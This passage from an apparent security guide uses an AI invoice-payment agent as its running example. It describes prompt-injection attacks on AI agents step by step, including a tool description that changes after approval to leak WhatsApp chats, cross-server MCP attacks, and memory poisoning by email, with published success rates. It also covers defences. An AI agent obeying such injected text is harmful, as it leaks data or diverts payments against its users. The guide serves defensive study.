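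Security companies also publish figures. PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, contains successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, while model developers have the opposite interest.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that all *n* fail.

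PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate in one of Anthropic's earlier tests as a meaningful risk. The risk grows with repeated attempts. At that rate, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^500).

| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
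|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.0% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.2% | 3.0% | 18.1% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

To keep the chance below 1% over 500 attempts, the success rate would have to be about one in 50,000. None of the tests above is large enough to demonstrate that.

Real attempts are not independent, however. VentureBeat gives figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer with extended thinking. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have needed only eight to reach that rate. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

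Opus 5's computer test suggests the reason. The attacker succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, always in the same scenario. The success rate was roughly 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average describes none of them. A company whose agent resembles the one in that scenario faces a better than even chance of a break-in after ten attempts, but couldn't learn this from the published average.

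Uneven rates like these make at least one success less likely than the formula predicts from the average rate, but an attacker who learns from each failure raises the chance. The company should therefore test its own agent on its own tasks, let the testers adapt their attacks, and record how many attempts each success took.

Each attempt to trick the invoice agent takes the fraudster one email. The company can make repeated attempts harder by pausing a sender's invoices after the first suspicious one, although a fraudster can use many addresses. The company has more control over how much the fraudster gains from a successful attempt. If each approved invoice has its own scoped token, the fraudster has little reason to send 500 emails.

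### Filters and training

A filter examines incoming text, outgoing actions or both, and blocks what looks like an attack. Microsoft also uses spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Filters are easy to add. Anthropic's probes cut successful attempts in the coding test by about two thirds.

Filtering can keep the agent from finishing its task. A filter called PromptGuard discards any document it flags, along with the data the agent needed. Under one attack on the small model Qwen3-4B, it blocked slightly more than PIPETTE did, but the agent completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time, according to Help Net Security. The invoice agent would probably lose some genuine invoices to such a filter, because an honest supplier's email that says "please use our new account and confirm" looks a lot like an injection.

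Training the model avoids some of this loss. PIPETTE teaches it to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. The trained model completed 64.95% of tasks when nobody was attacking, up from 61.86% before training. But the check does nothing against false data, because paying the invoice is what the company asked for.

A model trained on more attacks can be easier to hijack. The same researchers collected successful attacks with two automated tools and trained a copy of the model on each collection. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks was hijacked in up to 19 of 40 hard tasks, and the copy trained on 4,282 in up to 11. The researchers think that much of the larger collection repeated the same few tricks in different words. The test was small, but it is a good reason to ask a vendor how many distinct techniques it tested against rather than how many attacks.

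Filters and training make attacks less likely to succeed, but outside text can still reach a privileged action. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* acknowledges that no detector catches every attempt, so Google also uses fixed rules outside the model to control which links its agent may open.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a simpler test, which asks whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He called this combination the lethal trifecta. An agent with all three can leak private data, and removing any one of them blocks that path. Copilot had all three in EchoLeak, and so did the coding agents.

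The trifecta concerns stolen data. It doesn't cover a fraudster who wants the invoice agent to pay a false invoice, since that attack needs no private data to leave. Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, is broader. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes input that the company can't trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

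If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent or some other reliable check should approve its actions.

The invoice agent has all three. The company could split it into a reader, which opens emails but can't pay, and a payer, which can pay but never sees an email. The reader would pass on only a supplier's name, an invoice number and an amount. A hidden instruction in the email then couldn't reach the payer, as long as ordinary code checks the format of each field and there is no free-text field, such as one for comments.

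Splitting the agent makes it somewhat less useful, because the payer can't deal with an unusual invoice that needs an explanation, so a clerk has to handle it. An agent that follows the rule by having only two of the properties can also still do damage. For example, one that reads untrusted text and can change things might delete every draft payment without having access to any secret. The Rule of Two is a quick way to find the agents that need closer analysis, but passing it doesn't prove an agent safe.

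### Limits on outgoing connections

The most direct way to stop data from leaving is to block every connection the agent doesn't need. The invoice agent needs only the mailbox, the database, the bank and the second agent, so the harness can refuse any other connection. Unlike a filter, this rule doesn't depend on how the attacker phrases the email.

EchoLeak and the Hugging Face counters both got past a list of approved destinations. In each case, the approved destination passed something on, by fetching another address or by showing a public number. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic's documentation that permission to connect covers the whole destination, not just the operation the company has in mind.

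For every approved destination, the analyst should therefore ask what an outsider could observe there, for example by publishing a page, reading a counter, or receiving a message that the service forwards. An outsider could observe something through the company's bank, because anyone with an account can receive a payment with a reference. Blocking the bank is not an option, so the harness or the broker also has to restrict the contents of the request.

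The drawback is that the agent can no longer follow links. Some suppliers send a link to a download page instead of attaching the invoice, and the company would have to ask those suppliers for attachments or have a clerk download the file.

The agent must also be unable to change these rules. If they run in the same virtual machine and a hijacked agent can change that machine's settings, the list of destinations gives no protection. A firewall outside the virtual machine avoids this, but the infrastructure operator controls it unless the company runs its own. The operator could loosen the rules, although it still couldn't read properly encrypted traffic.

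### Human approval

A person who checks each payment closely before approving it can stop an attack that got past every other defence. Exame reports Anthropic's view that constant requests tire people and make them pay less attention to what they approve. For example, a clerk who confirms 60 payments a day will soon approve them without reading them.

It is better for the harness to ask the clerk rarely and show the details needed to decide. It could let a payment through if the account number and amount match existing records, and ask only about new or changed account numbers. As an illustration, 60 invoices a day might then lead to two or three questions.

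The harness should also build the approval screen from the payment request itself. If the model writes the summary shown there, the fraudster's email can influence the summary too. The EchoLeak attack used this kind of influence to keep the malicious email's role out of the model's answer.

An approval can also cover more than the person realised. Mindgard, a security company, reported in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI treat a user's approval of a folder as approval of all later changes to its files, whoever makes them. The three vendors closed the reports in 2026 without treating the behaviour as a flaw. For the invoice agent, an approval should apply to one account number and one amount, and lapse if either changes.

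### Separating control from untrusted data

CaMeL takes the idea of the reader and the payer further. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The model that decides what to do never sees untrusted text. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives only the company's task. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount, looks up the account number and makes the payment.
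2. A second model reads the email and fills in the three fields. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It attaches a label to each value that records where the value came from and who may see it. A value computed from several others inherits their restrictions.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's policy. The policy might require that the account number comes from the supplier database and that the reference contains only the invoice number.

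A hidden instruction in the email can make the second model fill in a wrong amount or reference. It can't add a step to the program or send the money to an account the attacker chooses.

On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The guarantees depend on the quality of the policies, which somebody has to write for every tool, and on the interpreter having no bugs. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS also mentions, similarly tracks information flow and enforces rules on it outside the model.

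The loss of seven percentage points is modest, but it falls on tasks whose steps depend on text the planning model isn't allowed to read. For example, the planning model can't write the program if the company asks the agent to "do whatever the email requests". The invoice agent's steps, however, are the same every time, so a programmer could write the program once and use a model only to read invoices. That would cost less and be easier to check than CaMeL, and many agents that handle money would probably benefit from the same design.

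A TEE is useful to a design like this because, as Forough and colleagues point out, someone with enough privileges on the host can bypass defences that exist only in software. Without a TEE, an operator could change a label or switch off a policy in the interpreter's memory. The TEE's measurements should include the policy files as well as the interpreter.

The labels record only where a value came from, so the interpreter would accept a false account number from the supplier database, as a broker would.

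## Check the tools and the protocol that connects them

Tools are another source of outside text. The harness puts each tool's description into the prompt. If another company develops a tool, that company writes the description and can change it later.

Suppose some suppliers start billing in Swedish kronor, and a developer adds a currency converter from a public directory to the invoice agent. The converter holds no credentials and has no access to the bank, but it could still divert a payment because of the way agents connect to tools.

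### How a tool connects

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent. In this case, it is the harness. A server is a program that offers tools, such as the supplier lookup. The host creates a client for each server, a component that exchanges messages only with that server. The harness runs four clients, one each for the mailbox, the database, the bank and the converter.

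In the current revision, from July 2026, a connection works as follows, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) and the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

1. The client may ask the server what it supports. The server returns its capabilities (the kinds of feature it offers, such as tools), usually its name and version, and sometimes instructions for the model in plain language.
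2. The client requests the list of tools. Each entry has a name, usually a description, and a schema, which is a formal definition of the arguments the tool takes.
3. The harness copies these entries into the prompt.
4. The model outputs a request to run a tool, for example to convert 46,000 kronor into euros, and the client sends it to the server.
5. The server runs the tool and returns text, images, links or structured data, which the harness adds to the prompt as usual.
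6. If the list of tools changes later, the server should notify the clients that subscribed to such notices, and they fetch the list again.

Text from the server therefore reaches the model through the instructions, the tool descriptions and the results. Error messages are a fourth route, because the specification recommends passing them to the model so that it can correct its request. If the converter's error message suggested a different account number, the model would read that too.

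MCP's designers wanted to keep each server from reading the whole conversation or seeing into other servers. This isolation limits what a server can learn, but it doesn't restrict what the server's text can make the model do.

A server can also annotate a tool, for example as read-only. Clients must treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls them hints and leaves each client to decide how much weight to give them. If the harness skips the clerk's approval for every tool marked as read-only, the tool's developer decides whether the clerk reviews its calls.

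### A description that changes after approval

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how a tool can do harm without ever running. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent with two servers. One was a trusted server that let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a "fact of the day". The attack went like this:

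1. The user installed the attacker's server and approved its tool, which had a harmless description.
2. When the server started for the second time, it sent a different description. This one told the model how to use the WhatsApp tool: send messages to a certain phone number, and include the user's earlier chats.
3. The harness put the new description into the prompt. It did not tell the user about the change.
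4. The user asked the agent to send a message. The model followed the description and requested a message to the attacker's number with the chat history in it.
5. The harness asked the user to confirm. The dialog showed an unfamiliar number and the word "Hi", with the stolen text far off to the right, where the user had to scroll to see it.

The trusted server sent the data while working as its developers intended. Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped, because the attack relied only on the tool description.

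Invariant Labs also tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message with similar instructions. This worked too and leaked the user's contacts, but it took more effort. The company suspects that tool results influence models less than tool descriptions do. If so, a tool description is a better place for an attacker's text than an email. The post gives no success rates, and the company sells a product against such attacks, so the post is best read as proof that the attack is possible.

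The currency converter could do the same to the invoice agent, with a new description that tells the model to pay invoices in kronor through a "clearing account". Code that takes the account number only from the supplier database would stop this, as it stops the same request in an email.

A TEE around the agent would not reveal the change, because the description arrives over the network after the hardware has measured the code. A TEE around the converter might not reveal it either. In Invariant Labs' attack, the same program contained both descriptions and switched between them, so its measurement would have been the same before and after, and somebody would have had to read the code to find the switch.

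A simpler defence is pinning. When a person approves a tool, the harness stores a hash of its complete definition. It recomputes the hash whenever it fetches the list of tools, and blocks the tool if the hash has changed. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a proposal to have servers publish such hashes was still open on 1 May 2026, and it isn't among the changes in the July revision. The company can pin tools without the server's help, and probably should even if servers publish hashes, since a dishonest server could publish a new hash along with its new description.

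### Three weaknesses in the protocol

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, looked for flaws in the specification itself, which every correct implementation would share. They studied a version from December 2024 and found three:

- Nobody verifies the capabilities that a server declares. A server could declare that it only offers documents to read, and later ask for something else.
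- A server's request can look like the user's. Through a feature called sampling, a server can ask the host's model to write something, and it can label its text with the role "user". None of the three applications that Maloyan and Namiot examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) showed users where such text came from.
- Trust spreads between servers. The results from all servers end up in one prompt, with no record of which came from where, so one server's text can lead the model to misuse another server's tools. The WhatsApp attack worked this way.

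To measure the effect, the experiment connected the same tools once through MCP and once directly, as ordinary functions that the harness calls. It ran 847 attack scenarios, 710 from two existing test collections and 137 new. Four of the five servers provided access to files, version control, a database and the messaging service Slack, and the fifth was deliberately hostile. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024.

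| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in documents | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| From one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Through sampling | Not possible | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

Attacks also succeeded more often as the number of servers grew. When the attacker controlled one server, the success rate rose from 47.8% with no other servers to 78.3% with five servers in total. Instructing the agent in its prompt never to pass data between servers without the user's consent lowered the rate for attacks across servers only from 61.3% to 47.2%.

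The doubling from 26.4% to 52.8% is weaker evidence against MCP than it looks. Sampling attacks are possible only with MCP, so the two overall figures may not cover the same attacks. Maloyan and Namiot also kept the tools, the hostile text and the prompting the same in both conditions, so it is unclear why a model would follow that text so much more often with MCP. The experiment doesn't show which feature of the protocol is responsible.

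The rates are also out of date. Newer models resist injected instructions far better, at least in their developers' tests, so 52.8% is a poor estimate of the risk to an agent built today. The three weaknesses don't depend on the model, though, so they could still exist.

### What the current specification has fixed

Before the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, client and server exchanged their capabilities once, in a handshake at the start of a session. The revision removed both the handshake and the session, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities.

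The first weakness remains, because a server still supplies its own description and nobody checks it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation warns that the protocol does not verify a server's name and version, and that clients should not rely on them for security decisions.

The new revision deprecates the second, sampling, which means that new software shouldn't use it, but it stays in the specification for at least twelve months. Servers can no longer send a sampling request unprompted, but they can still include one in their reply to a tool call. According to the documentation for the Model Context Protocol Python library, the request then reaches the same client code as before. A draft of the protocol's *Sampling* page still lets the server write a message in the user's role, and only recommends that a person review it. The company can avoid the problem today, because a client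 has to declare that it supports sampling. The invoice agent doesn't need the feature, so its clients should not declare support for it and should reject any sampling request.

The third is still the host's responsibility. The specification has the host enforce boundaries between servers, but doesn't define how to keep one server's text from influencing calls to another. Text from different servers still ends up in the same prompt, so a harness can follow the specification and remain open to the WhatsApp attack.

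The revision also creates a new place for credentials to leak. Without sessions, a server that needs to remember something between calls returns a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back in the next call. If the server requires a login, it should check the caller's rights on every call, so that the handle alone doesn't grant access. If the server has no login, anyone who has the handle can use it, so the handle is a credential in the model's input and belongs in the inventory with the others.

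The release did improve how logins are handled. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement includes a rule that a client may not reuse credentials from one login service with another. But SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the overhaul as shifting critical security duties from the protocol to developers and operators, who already had those duties for two of the three weaknesses.

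### AttestMCP

Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension of their own, AttestMCP. For the supplier database it would work like this:

1. An authority, for instance the company that makes the host application, checks who runs the server. A commercial operator proves control of its internet domain, and an open-source developer proves control of an account in a software registry.
2. The authority signs a certificate with the server's identity, the capabilities it may use and an expiry date.
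3. Each message carries the time, a random number and a message authentication code, which is a short value computed from the message and a secret key. The client rejects a message if the code doesn't match, if it has expired or if its random number has appeared before.
4. The client marks any sampling request with the server it came from.
5. Before data from one server goes to another, the user has to agree.

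Once a client has received a server's certificate, it gives a warning if the server connects without one. The checks add a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the client has stored the certificate.

When they ran the scenarios again with AttestMCP, the overall attack success rate fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. Attacks from one server to another fell from 61.3% to 8.7%. That second figure is a problem, because it also appears in a separate comparison of how strictly the host keeps servers apart:

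| Data flow between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP's default is the middle row, but Maloyan and Namiot credit it with the result in the last row and don't explain why. They assume that users review every request carefully, which would lower the rate, but they presumably assumed the same when they measured 31.7%. A company should therefore not expect a rate of 8.7% together with 87.4% of tasks completed. If the four kinds of attack counted equally and the true rate for attacks across servers were 31.7%, the overall rate would be about 19% rather than 12.4%.

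This would still be a large improvement. But most of the drop in attacks across servers comes from restricting data flow, which a harness can do without certificates. Maloyan and Namiot also didn't test attackers who adapt to AttestMCP.

AttestMCP's name causes a second misunderstanding. Forough and colleagues call the design TEE-backed in their survey, but it contains no TEE. It uses certificates and message authentication codes, and its "capability attestation" is the authority's signature. Unlike remote attestation, that signature doesn't show which code is running, so the certificate would remain valid even if the server's operator replaced all the code.

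### Why an attested tool can still be wrong

The two kinds of attestation could work together. Suppose the supplier database has a certificate, sends authenticated messages and runs in a TEE whose measurements the company has verified. A fraudster then phones an employee, poses as a supplier and gets the employee to enter a new account number. The invoice agent looks up the supplier, and every check succeeds:

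| Check | What it confirms | What it misses here |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The server belongs to the expected operator | The operator's records contain an error |
| Message code | Nobody changed the answer on the way | The answer was false when the server sent it |
| Remote attestation | The server runs the approved code | The approved code read a false record |
| Schema check | The answer is an account number in the right format | The account belongs to the fraudster |

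All four checks concern the answer's origin and form. None tests whether the answer is true, so a false record would pass, as would one that contains a hostile instruction. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge this limit of AttestMCP and attribute most of the remaining 12.4% to instructions in legitimately retrieved text.

Attesting the tool still helps against an impostor or the operator of the tool's machine. But to check whether the number is right, the company needs a source the fraudster can't reach through the database, such as a signed contract or a call to a phone number it already had.

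### Other attacks on the connection

Tool descriptions and results are only part of what can go wrong. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, sort 17 types of attack by the part of the system they target, and the main ones are:

| Target | Attacks in the benchmark | What it could mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Settings that drift from the approved ones, mismatched schemas, a client with a known flaw | An update switches off the approval step |
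| Client | Prompt injection, and confusing the model into choosing the wrong tool | The model calls a stranger's "supplier lookup" instead of the company's |
| Protocol | Changing messages on the way, and reaching a local server through a web browser | Somebody on the network changes an amount |
| Server | Flawed servers that run an attacker's commands, and malicious tools, documents, prompt templates, descriptions or settings | The converter's description changes |

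Each attack ran 15 times on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, on OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1 and on the code editor Cursor. Attacks on each of the four targets succeeded on at least one platform, and the core weaknesses in the protocol and the host affected all three. The success rate for prompt injection ranged from 0% on Claude Desktop to 100% on Cursor, so the choice of host matters a great deal. But zero successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%. Two add-on defences stopped fewer than 30% of attacks on average.

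Encrypted connections help against tampering with messages, and attestation that covers the configuration helps against tampering with settings. Neither helps against a malicious server that the company itself chose to connect.

### A checklist for admitting a tool

The main concern in the US National Security Agency's (NSA) May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, is that a server users have already approved can often change what it does without anyone having to approve it again. The guidance predates the July revision, but this concern still applies. The following list draws on the NSA's advice and the attacks above. A tool should pass every item before it goes live, and again whenever it changes.

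1. Ask whether the model needs the tool at all. If the harness always makes the same call at the same point, ordinary code can make it, and no description enters the prompt. The currency converter probably fails here, since a programmer can fetch the exchange rate and multiply.
2. Establish where the code comes from. Maloyan and Namiot found that 73% of the installation guides they surveyed had users run code straight from the internet without checking its integrity. Attackers also register names that differ from a well-known server's by one letter. Choose a project that somebody still maintains, have the code reviewed, and install that exact version.
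3. Run the server locally if it handles private data, as the NSA recommends. Otherwise, find out who operates it and what it stores.
4. Read everything that the server adds to the prompt, including the instructions and the descriptions of arguments. Use the same credential as the agent, because a server may show different tools to different callers. Better still, replace the descriptions with the company's own.
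5. Pin the approved definition, and block the tool if anything in it changes.
6. Give each tool a name that includes an identifier chosen by the company. Two servers may both offer a tool called "search", and the names that servers give themselves need not be unique.
7. Leave out features the agent doesn't use, sampling above all.
8. Give the server its own narrow credential. The NSA describes a GitHub server that acted with all of the user's permissions, which allowed malicious tools to copy private code into public view.
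9. Isolate the server from other programs, and limit which files it can open and which addresses it can reach.
10. Decide which other tools' data it may receive. The NSA suggests grouping tools by how sensitive their data is. A converter needs an amount and a currency, but no supplier names.
11. Check every argument and result against a narrow schema, including its length, and remove free-text fields where possible. The NSA advises treating outputs as untrusted even when they come from components that have passed review.
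12. For sensitive requests such as payments, add a signature and an expiry time to the message, because MCP itself relies on the encryption of the connection.
13. Log each call with its arguments and, where possible, a hash of the result. Keep an inventory of servers with their versions and known flaws, and scan the network for servers that nobody registered.
14. For any result that decides where money goes, write down which independent source confirms it and who checks that source.

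## Check what the agent remembers

If the harness saves a false answer from a tool, the answer can do harm long after the call. The analyst therefore has to list everything the agent stores, including copies that nobody thinks of as memory.

### Kinds of memory

For the invoice agent, the list looks like this:

| Memory | How long it lasts | Who can get content into it | Inside the hardware boundary? |
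|---|---|---|---|
| Current input | Until the run ends or the harness shortens the history | Anyone whose text reaches the prompt, including suppliers | Yes |
| KV cache | Usually until the run ends, longer if the software reuses it | Nobody directly, since the model computes it from the prompt | Yes, on a confidential GPU |
| Conversation records and checkpoints | Until somebody deletes them | The harness, which copies whatever the run contained | Only while in use, since the stored copies are on the operator's disks |
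| Searchable document store | Often without limit | The harness, the model if it has a tool for saving, and anyone who may add documents | Depends on where the store runs |
| Fine-tuned weights | Until the company replaces the model | Whoever supplies the training examples | Yes while the model runs, but often not during training |

A searchable document store, also called a vector store, turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the agent needs information, the store turns the request into numbers the same way and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the request's. The harness then copies those documents into the prompt.

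Checkpoints, saved copies of an agent's state from which it can continue after a crash, are easy to overlook. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how long popular systems keep them. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can save one after every step and sets no limit on their number. The hosting service E2B also saves the memory of running programs, and keeps each copy until somebody deletes it. Such a copy would include any credential that was in memory at the time, so the credential inventory should list it too.

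### Disclosure, rollback and poisoning

Suppose the operator copies the invoice agent's disk to read the company's payment history. If the virtual machine encrypts everything it writes and the key stays inside the TEE, the operator can't read the copy. The operator can still see how often the agent reads and writes.

The operator could also try to change the record. Authenticated encryption stores a check value with each entry, so software in the TEE detects any change to an entry. But an older copy of the whole disk also has correct check values, so if the operator restores it, decryption succeeds and the agent continues from an old state. To detect this rollback, the software must check that the record is current, which it can do using a counter that the operator cannot turn back.

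Neither measure helps against memory poisoning, where the agent itself saves something false. Suppose a supplier's email in March gives new bank details for an account that belongs to a fraudster, and the agent adds them to its notes. The TEE encrypts the note, the counter gives it the next number, and nobody tampers with it. In June the agent retrieves the note unchanged, with the fraudster's bank details still in it.

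### Poisoning an agent by email

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests an attack of this kind on office assistants. It assumes that the attacker can only send messages and that nobody can tamper with the agent's memory from outside, which is roughly what encryption and a counter are meant to guarantee. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the claim, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

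Across five agent designs and four models, the agents saved the false content about 98% of the time, and it took effect in a later task about 60% of the time. For the invoice agent, the fraudster would only have to replace the email address with an account number.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured separately whether an assistant saves a false memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. They made 700 pairs of documents and false memories, using documents such as legal filings, news articles and code, and hid the same attack text in each document. One model wrote that text and improved it with criticism from another.

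In 200 of the pairs, the false memory was meant to change what an agent does, for example how it handles files. The results for those pairs were:

- When the model itself decided what to save, it saved the false memory in 6.5% of cases (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 97.0% (GPT-5.4).
- If the later request was on a related subject, the system retrieved the memory 94 to 98% of the time. For unrelated requests this fell to 13 to 18%.
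- With the memory in the prompt and a related request, the agent acted on it in 60 to 89% of cases.
- The whole attack, from document to harmful action, succeeded in 3 to 66% of cases with related requests, depending on the model.

The retrieval rates are worrying for the invoice agent because its tasks are so similar. A false note about a supplier is relevant every time that supplier sends an invoice.

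The saving rates depend on the harness as well as the model. GPT-5.5 saved almost everything in a set-up modelled on OpenAI's own product, but less in those modelled on Anthropic's and Google's. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude. It worked in 24 of 25 cases on each, but they had picked these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that the attack works on real products but not how often. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) warns that the high rates published for an earlier attack came largely from idealised or controlled settings. A company should therefore test its own agent with its real records already in the memory store.

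### How well the defences work

Pulipaka and colleagues tested several defences against the original attack and then against a version adapted to each defence. One defence adds instructions not to follow requests in outside content to save memories, and uses an automatic method to improve the wording of those instructions. Another combines simpler instructions with markers around all outside text. The table gives the share of false memories saved in the 200 action cases, using the higher of the two attack results for each defence.

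| Model | No defence | Optimised instructions | Simple instructions and markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 1.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 4.0% | 28.0% |

Both defences help a lot, but neither works well on every model. With the optimised instructions, only 2.5% of the original attacks on Kimi succeeded, so a test without the adapted attack would have made the instructions look reliable. The adapted attack may still understate the risk, since it did worse than the original in several cases and a more persistent attacker could probably improve it.

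A company can also clean memories that the agent has already saved. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, found that without a defence, poisoned memories steered the answer towards the attacker's goal in 55 to 67% of cases. Memory sanitisation reduced this to 27%, and the agents still completed about 93% of their normal tasks. Torres and colleagues combine a policy on what to save with a screen that checks each memory before it enters the prompt. They report that this sharply reduces their own attack's success with little loss of usefulness.

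*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that defences against prompt injection only partly protect memory. One likely reason is that a poisoned memory, like a false invoice, doesn't have to contain an instruction. Code that takes the account number only from the supplier database, not from the agent's notes, also protects the invoice agent against poisoned memories.

### How a rollback pays an invoice twice

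A rollback does its damage without any false content. Suppose it goes like this:

1. On Monday night, the operator copies the virtual machine's encrypted disk.
2. On Tuesday, the agent pays the invoice for 4,200 euros and records the payment.
3. On Tuesday night, the operator switches the machine off, puts Monday's disk back and starts the machine again.
4. The code is unchanged, so attestation succeeds and the company's server releases the credentials.
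5. The agent finds the invoice in the mailbox and no payment in its record, so it pays another 4,200 euros.

The operator hasn't read or altered any protected data. The same thing can happen by accident if a technician restores a backup after a disk failure.

An outsider can sometimes cause a similar rollback by making the agent crash. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this on an invoice agent built with LangGraph. After a person approved the invoice, the agent paid it and then fetched a receipt from a service that the attacker controlled. LangGraph saved the agent's state only after both steps were complete. If the service sent a faulty receipt, the run failed after the payment, and the last checkpoint still showed the invoice as approved and unpaid, so the agent paid it a second time on the same approval.

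Banks and payment services often guard against repeated requests with a reference number. If a program repeats a request after a crash, it sends the same number again, and the bank ignores the duplicate. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail with an agent. In its test, a model wrote the reference number itself and wrote a different one after each restore, so the simulated bank treated every repeat as a new transfer. All ten runs with a restore paid twice, and none of the ten runs without one did. Ten runs is a small sample, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact rate.

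A restore can also bring back an approval the agent has already used. When Zheng and colleagues tested this with single-use approvals, a server that checked only the signature accepted the used approval both times, while one that kept a list of used approvals refused it.

The company can prevent most of this with ordinary code. The harness should build the reference from the supplier's number and the invoice number, so it stays the same after a restore. The credential broker should keep its own list of paid invoices and refuse a second payment for any of them. That list has to be on a server the operator can't roll back. If the broker runs in a TEE on the same provider's machines, the operator could roll back the agent and the broker together, and the single-use payment token would work again.

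Few designs deal with this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. It also warns that recovery can introduce new errors, including repeated payments and revoked permissions that become valid again.

### AgentStore and its counter

Omega, the confidential agent platform by Bodea and colleagues, has a component called AgentStore that is meant to detect rollback by the operator. It stores an agent's long-term memory as a log, to which the agent can add entries but in which it can't change old ones. When the agent saves something, Omega does the following:

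1. It gets the next value from a trusted counter, which can only go up, and adds this value to the entry.
2. It encrypts the entry, together with a check value, and writes it to the operator's storage.
3. When the agent reads the log, Omega decrypts the entry, checks that nobody has changed it, and uses the counter values to check that it is up to date.

In the example, suppose Monday's log ends with entry 811 and Tuesday's payment becomes entry 812. After the operator restores Monday's disk, the log ends at 811 but the counter is at 812. Omega can detect the missing entry, and the agent can stop before it pays anyone.

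This works only if the counter is harder to reset than the log. Bodea and colleagues cite earlier designs for the counter and don't discuss what it has to withstand. For the invoice agent, it would have to survive at least these events:

- The virtual machine restarts or loses power. A counter kept only in its memory would start again from zero.
- The operator restores the disk. If the counter is on that disk, it goes back to 811 as well, and everything appears to match.
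- The provider moves the virtual machine to another server. A counter in the old server's hardware would stay behind.
- The operator starts two copies of the agent from the same state. If each copy gets its own counter, both logs look complete and both copies pay.
- The machine crashes after the counter has moved to 812 but before the entry is on disk. This looks exactly like a rollback, so the company needs a way to find out which it was.

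The operator can also cut the agent off from its counter. The agent should then stop, because a late payment costs less than a double one. The simplest solution is probably to keep the counter on the company's own server, which already releases the bank token and could check the latest value before releasing it.

A counter also can't record a payment that was never logged. If the agent crashes after paying but before writing entry 812, neither the log nor the counter will show the payment. The harness should therefore log "about to pay" before it sends the request. If it restarts and finds that entry without a result, it should ask the bank whether the payment went through.

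Omega is a research prototype, and Bodea and colleagues didn't test AgentStore in their evaluation. The design is sound in principle, but a platform that encrypts its log doesn't necessarily have rollback protection.

### Document stores that several users share

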